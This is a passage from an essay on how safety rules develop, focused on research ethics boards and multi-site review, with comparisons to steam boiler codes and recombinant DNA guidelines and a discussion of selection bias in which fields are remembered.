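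### Research ethics boards: one study, many reviews

A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, decides whether a study treats its human participants acceptably. Some research hospitals had such boards before anyone required them. The US Public Health Service made local review a condition of its grants in 1966, and the National Research Act made the requirement law in 1974.

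Local review made sense when most studies took place in one hospital. It became awkward once a trial could involve dozens of hospitals, because each hospital's board might review the same protocol. Researchers who sent one protocol to many boards could see how far the boards agreed.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* tracked the review of an improvement study at 14 American hospitals. Thirteen reviewed the standard protocol independently, and one accepted another board's approval. All 14 approved the study, and the repeated reviews changed nothing in the protocol or consent form, though the hospitals could still differ in the type of review and the time it took. An improvement study probably posed few risks, so this may be an unusually easy case.

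*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports more disagreement among boards, in an international study in lower- and middle-income countries. Of 60 boards, 44 would let researchers include patients without asking each one for consent, and 47 of 62 wanted the full board to review the plan. The disagreement may have affected which patients the researchers studied. Boards had waived consent at 82% of the sites that took part, compared with 47% of those that didn't.

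In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, the time to a final decision on two protocols also varied, from 0 to 139 days, with a median of 38.5. Most of the changes that boards requested were to consent forms.

Some variation is defensible, since a board may know that local patients speak another language or distrust the hospital. But *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* observes that multiple reviews can lead to ethically unjustified differences between sites. None of these studies shows which boards protected participants better. That would require data on what happened to the participants, which approval records don't contain.

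Federal agencies came to support review by one central board, and in July 2011 the health department invited comments on making it compulsory for multi-site trials. Some hospitals were still more willing than others to defer to a central board. In 2016 the NIH adopted a policy that multi-site studies should use a single board. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* says this may speed up approval but creates new work, because the sites must choose a board and agree to give up their own review.

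### Whether local review was locked in

Of the three fields, this one comes closest to lock-in, which requires a known better alternative that is hard to switch to. The alternative has a name, and one hospital in the 14-hospital study used it. Switching was also hard, because a hospital that defers has to negotiate an agreement and trust strangers with its patients, and it may worry about being blamed if those strangers miss something.

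The weak point is the assumption that single review is better. It is almost certainly more consistent and should often be faster. If it also protects participants at least as well, hospitals were keeping an inferior system for multi-site studies. But if local boards catch dangers that a distant one would miss, some of the duplication was justified. The 13 independent reviews that changed nothing are evidence against the local boards, but 13 reviews of one study is a small sample.

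There were probably increasing returns as well. If only one hospital defers, it saves itself a review, but the trial still has to wait for the slowest of the others. Researchers benefit more as more hospitals join, as with the ten laboratories and their red-teaming protocol.

The NIH policy was a coordinated change, so it offers a test of this, though an imperfect one. A hospital that defers to a single board after 2016 may have been waiting for the others to do the same, or it may just want to keep its grant. It seems fair to conclude that local review of multi-site studies was partly locked in. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, it began as a sensible choice and became an avoidable error, if it was one, only after research had changed and a cheaper arrangement was available.

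### What separated the three fields

| | Steam boilers | Recombinant DNA | Research ethics boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast harm became visible** | At once, though the cause could stay hidden | No known outbreak followed, so evidence built up slowly | Delays show quickly, poor protection may never show |
| **Who paid for failure** | Workers, passengers and insurers | The public would have paid for an escape; researchers paid for caution | Participants, and patients waiting for results |
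| **Whether anyone pooled results** | Insurers did, and the government did once | Advisory and liaison committees did | Rarely |
| **Who could revise the rule** | ASME's standing committee and each state | The NIH | Federal agencies and Congress |

How quickly harm becomes visible matters, but it didn't alone determine how quickly a field adopted rules. Boiler explosions were plainly visible, yet the United States took nearly fifty years to get from its first boiler insurer to the ASME code. The feared harm from recombinant DNA never appeared, and the NIH had guidelines within two years of the pause in research.

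The fields differ more clearly in whether they pooled results. Hartford could write standards because it saw thousands of boilers. Ethics boards together examined many thousands of studies, but each board mostly saw its own, so when one approved a dangerous trial, the others might have learned little from it. Insurers had a commercial reason to collect this information because they paid for part of the damage, whereas an ethics board has no such stake in other boards' results.

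Revising rules takes people who want to revise them, as well as the power to do so. ASME's committee had to hear manufacturers, users and insurers, who wanted different things. In Massachusetts, the boiler board's rules have the force of law once officials file them, according to the current statute on the Massachusetts Legislature site, so the state can change a technical rule without passing a new act. The ethics boards had no similar routine for comparing one another's decisions and revising the system.

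### Which fields people remember

Three cases can't show how often early experiments lead to good standards, and the way writers find such cases adds bias. Some fields may have disappeared, along with their practices, after improvisation failed early. Others may never have codified anything. Writers looking for examples are less likely to find either kind because neither left a well-known code.

Suppose practitioners improvised safety procedures in 20 fields, and good standards followed in 8 of them. If people remember 6 of those 8 fields but only 3 of the other 12, good standards followed in two-thirds of the fields they remember, compared with 40% of all 20.

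Fields where informal practice worked so well that nobody needed a rule have no law or founding disaster to write about. Leaving them out can create the opposite bias, making codification look more necessary than it was.

The same selection affects which disasters are remembered. Brockton is famous partly because rules followed it. Fitch mentions that 36 boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but that event plays no part in ASME's account of its code. Langlois and colleagues make a related complaint about steamboat history, which earlier writers described as a failed unregulated system giving way to enlightened federal rules. The explosion rate was already falling before 1852, which doesn't fit that story, but researchers saw the decline only when they counted miles travelled as well as deaths.

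Much of the boiler record also comes from organisations with a stake in it, including ASME, the insurer and the inspectors' association. Their dates and counts are useful, but these organisations are poor judges of how much credit they deserve. A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every hazard that American insurers offered to inspect in 1900. Researchers could then check whether a standard emerged for each hazard and whether accidents fell.
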